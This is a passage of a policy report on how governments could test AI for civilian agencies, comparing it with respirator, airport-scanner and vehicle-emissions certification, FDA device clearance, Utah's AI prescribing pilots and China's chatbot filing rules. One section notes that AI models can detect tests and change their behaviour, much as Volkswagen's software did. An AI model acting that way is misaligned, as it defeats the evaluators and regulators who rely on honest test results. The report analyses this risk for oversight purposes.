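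In November 2026 the business committee listed ten gaps in Britain's rules for AI safety. The committee said the rules provide no legal right of access to models and no power to restrict or halt deployment, and do not require independent checks on companies' safety claims or evidence of safety before release. It was also concerned that nothing obliges a company to act when its own safety assessment differs from the government's.

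A right of access would be the smallest change. The institute could do much the same work as now, but a company could no longer withhold a model because the timing was inconvenient. A power to halt deployment would change the institute's relationship with developers more. Developers now hand over models with some filters off, partly because the testers cannot use the results against them. The committee thinks a government accountable to Parliament should decide what risk is acceptable, with researchers informing its decisions. On that principle, a minister or regulator would use the power, not the institute.

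Either power would have limits abroad. The committee notes that firms in the United States and China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the advanced models. Britain could forbid a company to sell an untested model to British customers, but the company might then release it everywhere else first. A British law could also have subjected Anthropic to conflicting demands in September, with Britain requiring early access and another government asking the company to refuse it. Burnham wants a G20 agreement on AI in 2027, which might prevent such conflicts if the United States joined it.

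### What an American agency could copy

A US civilian agency could adopt several of the institute's methods cheaply. Inspect is free. The agency could also test a benefits chatbot's capabilities and safeguards separately, with one team measuring how often its advice is right and another trying to make it reveal a stranger's records. It could ask CISA to check its test environment, as the institute asked the NCSC, but preferably before an accident rather than after one. Most agencies would find it harder to publish a frank account of their failures within a week, but doing so costs nothing and helps other laboratories avoid the same mistakes.

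The agency would have more leverage over developers than UK AISI, which has to persuade them to lend it models. As a buyer, the agency could make testing a condition of the contract. It also would not need a foreign government's consent to test an American model.

The institute's ties to the prime minister and the intelligence services are harder to transfer. Jade Leung was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI until the end of September 2026, when she moved to part-time roles, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Adam Beaumont, its interim director before de Zoete, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. An alarming result could therefore reach the head of government or the intelligence services through people who understood it. In Washington, CAISSI's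 director was one of many people with a say when officials decided what to do about Mythos, and the head of a laboratory inside a benefits agency would have even less access to the White House.

These connections also leave the institute exposed to a change of prime minister. A British prime minister can reorganise departments without passing a law, so Burnham could move the institute to the centre of government in a single announcement, and a successor who found its results inconvenient could move it out just as quickly. An American agency laboratory with its own statute and budget line would take longer to set up but would be harder to sideline.

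A similar American laboratory would also need computing power. UK AISI has priority access to national supercomputers, and the nearest American equivalents belong to the Energy Department. A benefits agency could manage without supercomputers, since checking a finished product on a few thousand claims takes much less computing than searching for the limits of a frontier model.

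## Federal laboratories that certify respirators, airport scanners and cars

NIST's centre for frontier models and UK AISI can find faults in a model but cannot keep it off the market. Some older federal laboratories have more power. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) approves respirators for use at work. The Transportation Security Laboratory tests airport scanners before the government buys them, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) certifies cars before anyone can sell them. All three belong to civilian agencies.

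| | Respirators | Airport scanners | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | NIOSH, Pittsburgh | Transportation Security Laboratory, Atlantic City, New Jersey | EPA, Ann Arbor, Michigan |
| What it tests | Every new model | Every type the government may buy | A sample of new models, and some cars already on the road |
| Pass mark | Published in a regulation | Classified | Published in a regulation |
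| Effect of a refusal | The maker cannot call it "NIOSH Approved" | The government does not buy it | Nobody can sell it in the United States |

### The N95 test

Before NIOSH will accept an application for a respirator, the maker needs data showing that the respirator passes the tests in the federal regulation, 42 CFR Part 84, according to Nelson Labs' *Respirator Testing Requirements* (2022). The maker can run these tests itself or hire a private laboratory. It also pays NIOSH a fee for each application, based on the type of respirator.

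NIOSH then does its own tests. The N95 is the white mask that hospital staff and builders wear, and eCFR's *Filter efficiency level determination test* sets out how to test its filter. A technician takes 20 filters out of their packaging and leaves them for about 25 hours in air at 38°C and 85% relative humidity. Within the next ten hours, the technician mounts each filter in a holder and blows air carrying fine salt particles through it at 85 litres a minute, while an instrument measures how many particles get through. The test continues until 200 milligrams of salt have reached the filter. All 20 filters must stop at least 95% of the particles throughout the test.

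The air may carry at most 200 milligrams of salt per cubic metre, so it delivers no more than 17 milligrams a minute. A full test therefore takes at least 12 minutes per filter, or about four hours for all 20 on one machine.

NIOSH's *42 CFR Part 84 Respiratory Protective Devices* explains that the regulation uses particles of about 0.3 micrometres because that size gets through filters most easily. Filters catch larger and much smaller particles better, so a mask that stops 95% of the test particles should stop an even larger share of the others. The laboratory therefore does not have to test every kind of dust a worker might breathe.

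Even if all 20 filters pass, up to about 14% of the maker's filters could still be below standard, by the formula for a test with no failures. But the laboratory measures each filter's efficiency, which gives it more information than a pass or fail. If all 20 filters stop 99% of the particles, a failure elsewhere in the batch is much less likely than if they all stop 95.1%. A laboratory that marks a benefits system's advice as right or wrong has no similar margin to measure.

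### Checks after approval

A factory can change its materials or get careless after sending in 20 good filters. So NIOSH audits factories, reviews makers' quality systems and tests approved respirators that it takes off the shelf, according to Gaulin in *NIOSH Updates Respirator Approval Program to Speed Certifications and Curb Counterfeits*. It can also revoke approvals, as it did with seven of Honeywell's in 2022. 3M Scott Fire & Safety voluntarily gave up 134 approvals in 2025. An approval applies only to the design that NIOSH tested, so users may not alter an approved respirator, even to make it fit better.

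NIOSH has over 9,000 active approvals, according to its *About Respirator Approval Program* (2025). The approval mark is valuable enough that other firms fake it. Between January 2025 and the summer of 2026, NIOSH (2026) got more than 1,000 misleading online listings removed, offering over 36,000 items in total. A government certificate for AI would probably attract similar fraud. A vendor could also make a vaguer claim, such as "tested by NIST", which might be true and still mislead a hurried buyer.

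### The pandemic and the layoffs

In 2020 hospitals needed far more N95 masks than approved makers could supply. That August, NIOSH told manufacturers it had moved applications for particle-filtering masks, including those from new makers, ahead of other applications (NIOSH 2020). It resumed normal processing in July 2023 (NIOSH 2023).

NIOSH also tested the filters of masks it had not approved, because hospitals were buying them anyway. It warned that these results covered only the filter and did not show that a mask was equivalent to an approved N95. A mask with an excellent filter can still leak around the edges. This was a sensible compromise. In an emergency, an AI laboratory could likewise publish a quick, partial test result and state clearly what it leaves out. Buyers might, however, treat the partial result as an approval.

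The layoffs of 2025 hurt the laboratory more than the pandemic had. That spring the Department of Health and Human Services sent layoff notices to about 90% of NIOSH's staff. The Pittsburgh laboratory had already shrunk from 120 employees to 70, TribLive reported, and those who remained expected to lose their jobs in June. The laboratory was partway through reviewing about 100 applications, according to CBS News' *Worker safety agency NIOSH lays off most remaining staff*. It could not refund makers' fees, and its warnings about counterfeits stopped. New standards for firefighters' breathing apparatus were due that year, and no equipment had been certified to meet them. The department nevertheless announced that NIOSH's essential services would remain "fully intact and uninterrupted".

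Johnson (2025) reports in *NIOSH Approval of Respirators Alive and Well (After a Close Call)* that nobody worked on respirator approvals for six weeks. For a time afterwards, staff could review applications but not test anything. The department reinstated 328 NIOSH employees in May, after lobbying by 460 industry, labour, professional and scientific organisations and by 28 unions. Dan Glucksman of the Industrial Safety Equipment Association, which represents manufacturers, doubted that the administration had "realized how many friends the Respirator Approval Program had".

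A court order may also have helped. The Keystone's *Job cuts reversed at Pittsburgh lab that certifies nation's respirators* reports that the laboratory's staff learned their jobs were safe on the day a federal judge ordered other NIOSH employees back to work, but that it is unclear whether the two events were connected. The department revoked the remaining layoff notices in January 2026. UCSF's *Victory! NIOSH Staff Reinstated!* puts the number of jobs restored at about 873, while Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS reverses 1,000 CDC layoffs* gives about 1,000. Congress then provided $366.8 million for NIOSH as a whole for fiscal year 2026.

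Respirator makers had a strong reason to defend the laboratory that regulates them, because without an approval they could not sell new products as NIOSH Approved. A laboratory that tests AI for civilian agencies might have fewer defenders. If its tests were optional, vendors could sell to agencies just as easily after it closed, and some would welcome its closure.

NIOSH's *eNews* (2026) reports that approvals have since become faster, with the average application taking 100 days in 2024 and 65 days between mid-May 2025 and January 2026. NIOSH credits simpler procedures, training staff to do each other's jobs and giving applicants more help. But the period covered by the new average starts just after the six-week shutdown, so the average may leave out much of that delay. For part of that period, the laboratory had also dropped its research and worked only on approvals.

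NIOSH granted 528 approvals in 2025, despite the shutdown, but only 142 in the first half of 2026, including 87 for breathing apparatus with its own air supply and 43 for particle-filtering masks. Fewer makers may have applied, or the laboratory may have had less capacity, so the shorter waiting time does not prove that the laboratory has fully recovered.

### Airport scanners

The Transportation Security Laboratory's work is more dangerous than NIOSH's because it tests machines with real explosives. The science directorate of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs the laboratory. According to Hallowell (2008), it grew out of the Aviation Security Improvement Act, which also led to a certification standard for machines that detect explosives in luggage. Congress funded the laboratory directly in its early years. HSToday's *New Explosives Detection Lab Opened by DHS S&T* reports that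 it dates from 1992 and occupies a secure 12-acre campus.

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), another part of DHS, buys and operates the scanners. The laboratory is therefore separate from the buyer, though both answer to the same secretary. Lee Spanier, the laboratory's director of test and evaluation, described its certification tests to Federal News Network as "the final exam" before TSA decides what to buy.

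TSA writes a detection standard for each type of screening machine, and GAO's *TSA Should Ensure Screening Technologies Continue to Meet Detection Requirements after Deployment* (2019) describes what the standards contain. Each standard gives the smallest amount of each explosive that the machine must detect and the range of densities the explosive can have. It also sets the minimum share of explosives the machine must find and the maximum share of harmless items it may flag. Without the limit on false alarms, a machine could pass by flagging every bag. TSA screened about 1.4 million checked bags a day in 2019, so each additional percentage point of false alarms would give staff about 14,000 more bags to check every day.

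When intelligence agencies learn of a new homemade explosive, government scientists have to make samples before a laboratory can write a standard for it. They scan the samples and sometimes detonate them to find out how much would threaten an aircraft. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory then works out which combinations of density and chemical make-up a scanner should flag. This is difficult because many homemade explosives look much like the gels and liquids in ordinary luggage.

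A maker can get help from the laboratory before the formal test. This "readiness" stage takes from ten days to more than two years, depending mostly on the maker, according to Baum (2012). For the formal test, the maker delivers the machine, sets it up, trains the operators and leaves, so it cannot adjust the machine when it starts to miss things. The laboratory's director told AFCEA that some machines do not perform in the test as their makers claim.

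A machine that passes the DHS laboratory's tests goes to TSA's Systems Integration Facility for tests of its reliability and maintenance, then to a few airports for a trial with real passengers. TSA can buy it in quantity only after that trial. GAO found that the whole process, from developing the technology to installing it, took two to seven years. Under one standard for machines that detect traces of explosives, one maker's software took four years to reach airports and another's took seven.

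TSA's newest standards are therefore well ahead of the machines it has installed. In August 2019 all of its fully deployed scanners met standards from 2012 or earlier, and the scanners for bottled liquids met one from 2006. TSA had approved newer standards for body scanners in 2016, but the manufacturer could not build a machine that met them. TSA still writes standards that machines cannot yet meet, to give manufacturers a target. This is reasonable as long as passengers and politicians know which standard the installed machines meet.

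### Scanners that fail in use

In 2015, undercover tests by the DHS inspector general exposed weaknesses at airport checkpoints. DHS responded by sending a sample of trace detectors and bottled-liquid scanners from airports back to the laboratory. Some no longer met the requirements they had once passed, because they missed too many explosives, raised too many false alarms, or both. One trace detector's success rate was far below the required level. TSA blamed poor maintenance and tightened its controls, but GAO pointed out that TSA could not know whether the new controls worked because it did not retest the machines.

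Staff calibrated the scanners regularly. For a luggage scanner, an officer runs a kit of items with known densities through the machine and checks that they appear correctly on the screen. This shows the scanner is working, but a machine can pass while its ability to find explosives gets steadily worse. An agency could make the same mistake with a chatbot by relying on a check every morning that it answers a few standard questions.

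TSA began to require reviews of installed equipment in 2020 and was still updating its policy when GAO followed up. Large scanners are hard to retest because TSA cannot set off live explosives in an airport or easily ship a body scanner to the laboratory in New Jersey. GAO also reported in 2022 that body scanning can lead to extra screening more often for some passengers, including transgender people, than for others. A machine can stay within its overall limit for false alarms and still raise far more of them for one group.

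GAO also found that in five of the seven explosives assessments it examined, TSA and DHS scientists had not consistently recorded important steps, such as how they prepared the samples. TSA could not explain why it had rejected one proposed standard, because the officials involved had left. If an agency set a pass mark for AI without recording its reasons, later officials would not know whether they could safely change it.

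### How the EPA certifies cars

The EPA relies mainly on carmakers to test new models because there are far too many for it to test itself. Under the Clean Air Act, a maker needs a certificate of conformity for each "test group", a set of vehicles that share an engine design and emission controls. According to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018), the maker tests the cars at its own expense and sends in the results. The EPA retests some cars in Ann Arbor, chosen partly at random and partly because of particular risks such as new technology.

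In these tests the car stands on rollers that imitate the resistance of a road, and equipment collects its exhaust to measure pollutants such as nitrogen oxides. There are five standard tests: city driving, motorway driving, aggressive driving, hot weather with the air conditioning on, and cold weather. The city test lasts 1,874 seconds, about half an hour. The regulations specify the car's speed throughout, so every car speeds up and slows down at the same moments and the results are easy to compare.

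After a car model is certified and sold, its maker must test customers' cars at about 10,000 and 50,000 miles, and the EPA tests some too. If many of them fail, the maker may have to recall the model.

### How Volkswagen beat the test

An engine's computer constantly reads speed, temperature, gear and other data. Because the standard tests follow a published pattern, software can recognise a test from these readings. Volkswagen wrote software for its diesel cars that did this, turning the emission controls fully on during a test and turning important parts of them off in normal driving. Cars with the smaller engine then gave off up to 40 times the permitted pollution, and those with the larger engine up to nine times. About 580,000 vehicles in the United States carried the software, according to Shepardson's *EPA watchdog to review emissions testing checks after VW case*.

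Researchers outside the EPA discovered this. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, paid West Virginia University to measure diesel cars' emissions in normal use. The council had planned to report on the success of clean diesels, according to Green Car Reports' *EPA watchdog calls emissions testing improved, says more could be done*, but the researchers measured nitrogen oxides at up to 35 times the limit. The study alerted the EPA in 2014, and the agency publicly accused Volkswagen in September 2015. By January 2017 the company owed $4.3 billion in civil and criminal penalties, and prosecutors had charged six of its executives and employees.

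The EPA gave its inspector general three explanations for missing the fraud. Diesels were such a small share of American cars that they did not seem to merit special attention. Volkswagen had not disclosed the software, although the law required it to. The EPA's retests also used the same standard tests as the manufacturers, so they were certain to produce the same misleading result. Retesting in a government laboratory can catch a manufacturer who invents data but not a product that recognises the test.

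The EPA had plenty of warning that carmakers might do this. It had dealt with devices that weakened emission controls since 1973, and in 1974 it caught Volkswagen failing to disclose two of them on about 25,000 cars. In response, the agency added standard tests and demanded fuller disclosure over the years. Outside experts told the inspector general that they had expected large penalties and reputational damage to deter fraud. Roadside sensors in Colorado had recorded unusual emissions from Volkswagen cars before the West Virginia study, but nobody noticed until they looked back at the data.

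After the scandal, the EPA told carmakers that it might test any vehicle under any conditions that could reasonably occur in normal driving. This "special testing" includes variations on the standard tests, new tests, and on-road exhaust measurements with portable equipment. The testing soon exposed other carmakers, and in January 2017 the EPA accused Fiat Chrysler of using an illegal device in diesel Jeeps and Ram trucks.

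In 2018 the inspector general judged the new controls effective and found no sign that managers had pressed staff to approve cars improperly. But the EPA had no written procedures for special testing, and the inspector general worried that the agency might drop this testing when money was short. The number of staff who checked cars had stayed flat since 2012, while applications and cars on the road had increased. The EPA agreed to write the procedures.

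### What AI testing could borrow

The EPA now publishes its limits but keeps some of its tests secret. The inspector general recommended telling carmakers in general terms what to expect from special testing without revealing the methods. A laboratory testing an AI system that advises on benefit claims could likewise publish the maximum error rates and keep the test claims secret. TSA keeps even its pass marks secret, because a terrorist could use them to work out how much explosive to carry. That reason might apply to tests of an AI model's ability to plan an attack, but not to tests for errors in benefit claims.

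NIOSH's practice of testing products off the shelf would be especially useful for chatbots, because a vendor could give the laboratory a carefully prepared version and sell agencies a cheaper one. The laboratory could check by asking the same questions through an ordinary customer's account and comparing the answers. This is easier than retesting a scanner because the laboratory doesn't have to use explosives or move equipment. The laboratory could also check successful appeals and complaints for signs of trouble, as the EPA could have done with the Colorado data.

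The power to refuse approval makes these checks matter more, but it also means that new products must wait when a laboratory closes. The NIOSH shutdown was manageable partly because thousands of approved respirators stayed on sale. If every update to a benefits system needed approval, six weeks without a laboratory could leave agencies using software with known faults. A law that gave a laboratory this power would need a procedure for urgent repairs and some protection for the laboratory's staff and budget.

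### Where the comparison fails

A respirator stays much the same after approval, but a vendor may change an AI model every few weeks. The EPA reduces its work by issuing one certificate for a whole test group of cars, and an AI laboratory might similarly issue one for all products built on the same model. This would be riskier because each vendor adds its own instructions and filters. Airport scanners are a closer comparison because their software also changes, but TSA's updates take years.

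The three laboratories also know what to measure. Two competent laboratories can agree on how much nitrogen oxide a car emits, even if people disagree about how much it should be allowed to emit. Experienced caseworkers, however, may disagree about the correct advice on a difficult disability claim because they interpret the rules differently. AI also has no known equivalent of the 0.3-micrometre particle, a single worst case that a laboratory can test in place of all the others.

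Disclosure is also harder for AI. Volkswagen's engineers knew what their software did, and the company broke the law by hiding it. AI models can detect tests and change their behaviour without being programmed to. Their developers could not give a regulator a complete list of the conditions that trigger such changes, even if they wanted to. Regulators would therefore have to rely more on surprise tests and checks in normal use than they do for cars.

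A detailed regulation can also shut out new products. Soldiers and police already use respirators that combine the wearer's own air supply with a filter, but NIOSH cannot approve them for other workers under the current regulation. The government proposed a change in 2024 and planned to issue the final rule in November 2026, according to the American Industrial Hygiene Association (AIHA, 2026). If an AI regulation took as long to amend, vendors could stop selling a type of system before agencies were allowed to use it.

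## Where AI already needs approval: medical devices in the US and chatbots in China

Some kinds of AI already need a government's approval before the public can use them. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise most software that counts as a medical device, such as a program that looks for tumours in X-rays. In China, companies must file with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, before they offer the public chatbots or other generative AI that could influence public opinion. Both regulators leave most of the testing to the company that makes the product. This is one reason they can decide in months, whereas a decision on a new airport scanner takes years.

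### How the FDA clears an AI device

The FDA puts medical devices in three classes. Class I is for low-risk devices such as bandages, class II for moderate-risk devices, and class III for devices that keep people alive or could seriously injure them, such as pacemakers. Nearly all AI devices are in class II. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, a study of 691 devices that the FDA cleared up to 2023, lists all of them in class II.

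Makers of the highest-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence that the device is safe and effective. A lower-risk device with no equivalent on the market can go through the De Novo route. Most makers of AI devices use an easier route called 510(k), after a section of the law. They have to show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, known as the predicate. The FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, according to Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. Of these, 1,553 came through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. About three quarters are for radiology. According to IntuitionLabs, the FDA finds devices for the list by searching its public summaries for AI terms, so the true total is probably higher.

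A company with software that flags bleeding in brain scans, for example, would pick a similar product as its predicate. It would run its software on stored scans that radiologists had already read, then send the FDA the results. Reviewers check the study and can ask for more data, but they don't normally run the software in their own laboratory. The company pays for the study and pays the FDA a fee. In product-safety terms, this is first-party testing followed by an official decision.

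Each new device is judged against its predicate, so standards can slip from one clearance to the next. Suppose, hypothetically, that a program could miss two percentage points more bleeds than its predicate and still count as equivalent. If the first program caught 95% of bleeds, the fifth in the chain could catch only 87% without any clearance breaking the rules. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar weakness, in which gaps in evidence pass from one device to the next because many predicates lack rigorous clinical evidence themselves.

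### How strong the evidence is

Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for trials of the 1,357 AI devices they counted as authorised by December 5, 2025. They linked 34 devices to a registered trial and 12 to posted results. Only three had a study whose main measure was a patient outcome, such as death, serious illness or readmission to hospital. Among the 1,059 radiology devices, three had a registered trial. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials, and 25 of the trials had 500 participants or fewer.

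The count of trials is probably too low, because the researchers found registered trials through links in the FDA's summaries and would have missed any that the summaries left out. They also accept that the FDA monitors devices in ways the public cannot see. Some devices hardly need a trial of patients' health. A program that measures the width of an artery, for example, mainly has to measure it correctly.

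The published evidence of accuracy is also thin. *Benefit-Risk Reporting* found details of a study for only 368 of its 691 devices. Six had a randomised trial, and 31 reported the participants' demographics. The median sample size, where available, was 300. For example, if 150 of 300 brain scans show a bleed and the software catches 143 of them, its measured detection rate is 95%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 91% to 98%.

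*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* points out that 510(k) clearance does not require a prospective test on people. The first hospital to buy a device may therefore be the first to try it on new patients, unless it pays for a trial or hires a private assurance laboratory for health AI. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an analysis of 950 devices in which 6% had been recalled, nearly half of those within a year of clearance. A recall may involve only a software correction, but early recalls suggest that ordinary use exposed faults the maker's study had missed.

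*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* concludes that if weakly tested devices turn out to have more problems, hospitals should introduce them in a controlled way, with closer monitoring, until robust evidence exists.

### Updates that the FDA approves in advance

A device maker ordinarily needs a new authorisation for each significant change to its software. With a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes future changes when it first applies, and the FDA reviews them together with the device. The agency issued final guidance on these plans in December 2024, according to Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*, and the current version dates from August 2025. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing,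 checking and introducing them, and their likely impact.

The brain-scan company could plan to retrain its software every three months on images from new types of scanner. Its plan might reserve some scans solely for testing and require each version to catch at least 95% of bleeds and do no worse on any older scanner. The company could release only versions that met both requirements, and would not need to submit another application for them. If it also wanted the software to look for skull fractures, it would need to go back to the FDA.

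This works well for a company that trains its own model and knows what it will change. A vendor of benefits software may rent its model from another company, which can replace the model in ways the vendor cannot predict. The vendor could still commit to passing a set test. An agency might approve any future version that stayed below a stated error rate on claims the vendor had never seen. The agency should run that test itself, rather than depend on companies to follow their own plans honestly, as the FDA's system does.

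### The job cuts of 2025 and the missing chatbots

Like the respirator laboratory at NIOSH, the FDA lost staff in 2025. In February it dismissed some device reviewers in a government-wide removal of newer employees, then asked some of them back within days. In March the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees both agencies, announced that the FDA would lose about 3,500 jobs but said the cuts would not affect reviewers.

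Respirator approvals stopped for six weeks in 2025, but AI authorisations rose. By Mesko's count, the FDA authorised 335 AI devices that year, up from 235 in 2024, and another 181 in roughly the first half of 2026. The number of decisions is reassuring, but these figures don't measure how carefully the remaining staff made them.

Mesko reports that none of the devices on the list in September 2026 used generative AI. In August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices, asking the public how it should assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. The FDA's long experience is therefore with programs that do one job, such as finding a bleed. That experience is a limited guide to approving a chatbot, which has to respond to questions that nobody thought to test.

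### Utah's staged pilots

Utah has tried a different method, loosening supervision of a company's AI as it treats more real patients. In October 2026 the state let an AI from Nolla Health write first prescriptions for acne, choosing only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions for the next 400 after they are made, and then checks a weekly sample, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026).

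The legal basis is a contract that relaxes certain state rules for one company, Nolla, for 12 months. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires Nolla to follow the safety protocol it proposed, and every party must sign any change to that protocol. Nolla cannot use its terms of service to escape liability for physical harm. It also cannot advertise the agreement as an endorsement, because the state has not approved the technology. Utah cannot waive federal law, so Nolla must obtain any federal permission it needs.

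Doctors resisted an earlier pilot. In January 2026 Utah began letting an AI from Doctronic renew existing prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes. Physicians were to check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that in April the state's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), calling each agreement "a controlled test" and noting that a physician was still reviewing every refill.

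The pilot continued, and results from its first five months appeared in May. The AI had generally agreed with the physicians, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. But the sample was small, and the physicians who judged the AI were Doctronic's own. The state has since begun an independent review. Arranging it before the pilot started would have been better, because the reviewers could then have decided what to record.

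### When staged use can replace a laboratory test

The number of prescriptions reviewed at each stage limits how low an error rate the review can establish. If a physician finds no serious error in Nolla's first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, and after 500 without one, it could be as high as 0.6%. Error-free reviews of Doctronic's 250 and 1,250 patients would give limits of 1.2% and 0.24%. Weekly samples are good for detecting a sudden collapse in performance but poor for detecting a slow decline. If 1% of prescriptions are wrong and a physician checks 50 a week, the physician has only about a 40% chance of seeing a wrong one in a given week.

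These limits also depend on the physician noticing every error. A physician who sees the AI's choice first may agree with it out of habit, especially after 90 good choices in a row. For at least some patients, the physician could write a prescription before seeing the AI's choice.

Staged use is reasonable for acne because a badly chosen cream usually does limited harm, the patient can see the problem, and a doctor can stop the treatment. It also produces evidence that old cases cannot, such as how well the AI performs when patients describe their symptoms badly. A laboratory test on old cases would still be worth doing first, since it is cheap and could find obvious faults before any patient is involved.

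Nolla's first stage would also work well for benefit claims. Caseworkers could decide a few thousand new claims without seeing the system's advice, and the agency could then compare their decisions with that advice. The system's mistakes would harm nobody, and the test would use real claims as they arrive. The later stages would be riskier for benefits than for acne, because people who are wrongly refused may not know it and may never complain.

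Staged use cannot replace laboratory testing where a single failure could be a disaster. An explosives scanner, for example, has to be tested before it is installed, because otherwise its flaws might be discovered only when it misses a bomb.

### China's question banks

In China, providers of generative AI services with "public opinion attributes" or the ability to mobilise people must file those services through the local office of the internet regulator, as Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* explains. The provider assesses its own service and submits a report with the filing. TC260-003, a technical document from 2024, set out this procedure, according to AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*. A national standard based on it, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect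 in November 2025.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has translated the new standard. The translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), shows how specific the standard's pass marks are.

| What the provider tests | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers contain any of 31 listed risks | 2,000 | 1,000 marked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of them |
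| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |
| Training data, for each type such as text or images | – | 4,000 items checked by people | At least 96% acceptable |

Providers must update the question banks at least once a month. The two refusal tests work well together because a model that refuses everything will pass one and fail the other. Few other governments have published such exact numbers for chatbots. With these numbers, a company can work out in advance whether it is likely to pass.

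However, the company writes its own test questions, so it can get a high score by writing easy ones. The standard also suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. If a company used the same questions for both, it would be training the model on the test questions. Some of the companies the standard covers, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek, helped to draft it, including the pass mark.

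The 90% figure is an average over very different risks. For 14 of the 31 risks, including breaches of privacy, the bank needs only 20 questions each. That is 1% of a bank of 2,000, so a model could get every privacy question wrong and lose only about one percentage point. Serious inaccuracy and unhelpful answers are also among the 14, so a chatbot could get every question on both wrong and still score 98%. This makes the test nearly useless to an agency that wants correct advice about benefits.

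### Political content in a safety score

The Chinese standard includes tests of both safety and political content. Its first group of risks, violations of "socialist core values", includes inciting people to subvert state power, harming the national image and undermining national unity. It also includes promoting terrorism and pornography, which many other governments restrict too. The remaining groups cover discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and inaccuracy in sensitive services such as medical information.

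Each risk in the first group needs at least 50 questions, compared with 20 for privacy. A company cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse to discuss politics, because the questions the chatbot should answer include some about China's system, beliefs, history and heroic martyrs. The chatbot has to discuss these subjects without producing anything forbidden.

A pass therefore reveals little about any one kind of safety. A chatbot that scored 90% might protect privacy well, or it might have earned most of its marks by avoiding criticism of the government. Separate scores for each kind of safety would distinguish these cases.

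The list of 31 risks has no category for hacking or for help with biological and chemical weapons, the dangers that most concern CAISSI and UK AISI, though a general entry for other illegal content might cover some of this. A provider could pass without testing whether its model would readily build browser attacks, as CAISSI found GLM-5.2 would.

American proposals can mix safety with politics too, as H.R. 9043 did.

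### What is known of the Chinese regime's effects

By October 31, 2026, providers had completed filings for 1,245 services, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The total at the end of 2025 was 748, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), so providers completed nearly 500 filings in the next ten months. Local offices had also registered 955 applications that use a model someone else has filed. These applications must display the model's name and either its filing number or their own registration number.

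Foreign products go through the same process. Apple Intelligence completed its filing for tablets and laptops, according to a headline on the page of Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

Beijing officials said in February 2026 that filing took two months on average after the city began giving companies individual guidance (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026). That figure may not include the time a company spends preparing its question banks, and filing may take longer in other cities.

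The growing list shows that Chinese companies have been able to launch hundreds of services under the regime, but it is much less clear whether the regime has made those services safer. The official notice gives the number of services that completed filing but not the number that failed or gave up, and there appears to be no public study of how approved chatbots behave in use. CSET doubts that the stricter measures can be enforced, because competition among Chinese AI companies is fierce and new models come out quickly.

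### Speed, updates and the power to refuse

The FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) application within 90 days, not counting the time it spends waiting for the maker's answers. That is similar to Beijing's two months, and both regulators save time by reviewing a company's test report instead of running their own tests. A civilian agency's laboratory could do its own tests and be just as fast. Running 3,000 old claims through a vendor's system might take a few hours. Caseworkers need longer to settle the right answers for those claims, but they can finish before any vendor applies.

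The two regimes differ most in how they handle updates. The FDA approves a limited set of changes in advance and expects to review others before they reach patients. The Chinese standard calls for providers to repeat their own assessment after an important update. In September and October 2026, the Cyberspace Administration recorded changed filing information for only one of the more than a thousand services on its list. Many of those services must have updated their models in that time, so most updates seem never to go back to the regulator.

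Both regulators can keep a product off the market, but only if it falls within their definition of what needs approval. Abulibdeh and colleagues describe the Epic Sepsis Model, which more than half of American hospitals adopted. It missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. It does not appear to have gone through FDA clearance, so the FDA's power to refuse it did not help. Federal agencies can similarly avoid their own testing rules by deciding that an AI system is not "a principal basis" for a decision.

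China's broad definition leaves fewer gaps, but some of its grounds for refusal are so vague that officials could use them against almost any chatbot. A company can measure whether its medical software catches 95% of bleeds, but it can only guess whether an official will think a chatbot's answer harms the national image.

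## Accredited private laboratories and licensed verifiers

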